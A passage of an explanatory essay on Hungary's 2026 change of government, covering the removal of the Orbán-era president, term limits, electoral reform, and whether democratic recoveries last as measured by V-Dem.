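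Magyar argued that Sulyok had failed to resist Orbán's abuses and that voters had given Tisza a mandate to remove him. Fidesz called the amendment an attack on the rule of law. Its parliamentary leader, Gergely Gulyás, said he would step down because the twelve-year limit would keep him out of the next parliament (ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026)). In August parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed from the Supreme Court, as president. At his swearing-in he said that one party had "captured the state" (The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026)).

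Supporters of the government can point out that these limits apply to everyone, including Magyar, and that removing Orbán's appointees restores independence. This argument has considerable merit, because waiting for every long term to expire would have left Fidesz in partial control for years. But a twelve-year limit hardly affects a party whose members have just arrived, and retirement ages were one of the tools Fidesz used against judges it disliked.

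Barring Orbán also gives future losers more reason to defy the result. In the earlier example, a ruler with a 30% chance of returning leaves if defiance has at most a 50% chance of working. If he knows that his successors will bar him for life, his chance of returning, *p*, falls to zero, and he leaves only if defiance has at most a 20% chance of working. Fidesz keeps its chance of returning because parties can replace their leaders. Prosecuting corrupt former officials raises the same problem, but letting them keep what they stole would encourage the next government to steal. The best compromise seems to be fair trials before independent judges, for acts that were already crimes when they were committed.

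Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, thinks the new government is doing well overall, despite some stumbles, but Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, worries that Magyar has chosen to use Fidesz's own methods against it. Sadurski also notes that the shares of votes and seats in 2026 were almost a mirror image of those in 2022.

Electoral reform will be the best test of the government's intentions, because Tisza would lose seats under fair rules. In July a deputy leader of its parliamentary group said the party wanted a more proportional system, so that no single party could easily win two thirds again (HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026)). In late October Szijarto still described this reform as a commitment. Tisza will be more tempted to put it off if it expects to be the largest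 party again.

### How often recoveries last

Many countries that slide towards autocracy turn back, but the recovery often doesn't last. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) summarises two studies. In the first, nearly 70% of 102 such U-turns between 1900 and 2023 ended in democracy. Of 39 countries whose democracies had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. In the second, which covered the last thirty years, 90% of the democracies that had fallen to autocrats and recovered went through another autocratic episode within five years.

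The second figure is alarming, but an "episode" can be a marked decline in a country's score that stops before democracy collapses. The sample of countries is also small, and those that have had one crisis probably have lasting problems, such as deep polarisation or weak courts, that would make another likely under any government. Hungary is worse placed than most of them because Fidesz had sixteen years to entrench itself, but better placed because the new government can change any law. By contrast, Poland's government after 2023 faced a hostile president with a veto.

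Studies like these depend on someone deciding how democratic each country is. The most widely used scores come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. In its 2026 report, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with about 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. It still classed Hungary as an autocracy, since the count predates the April election.

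V-Dem asks several experts on each country to rate things like press freedom and the fairness of elections. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for how strict each expert is. This method handles random errors well, but is less reliable if experts in many countries read the same gloomy news and all become more pessimistic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) examined more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that modern autocrats do much of their damage in ways that are hard to detect with such measures, and that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among the experts.

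Hungary supports V-Dem's reply. A measure based on who won would have recorded little change in April 2026 until the votes were counted, and a great improvement an hour later, although the result did not make the campaign any fairer. But close judgements can greatly affect V-Dem's totals. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, although the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024. Reclassifying India alone as a democracy would cut the share of people living in autocracies from 74% to about 56%. The experts who rate Hungary's 2026 election will also know who won it, and may judge the campaign less harshly than if Orbán had been re-elected.
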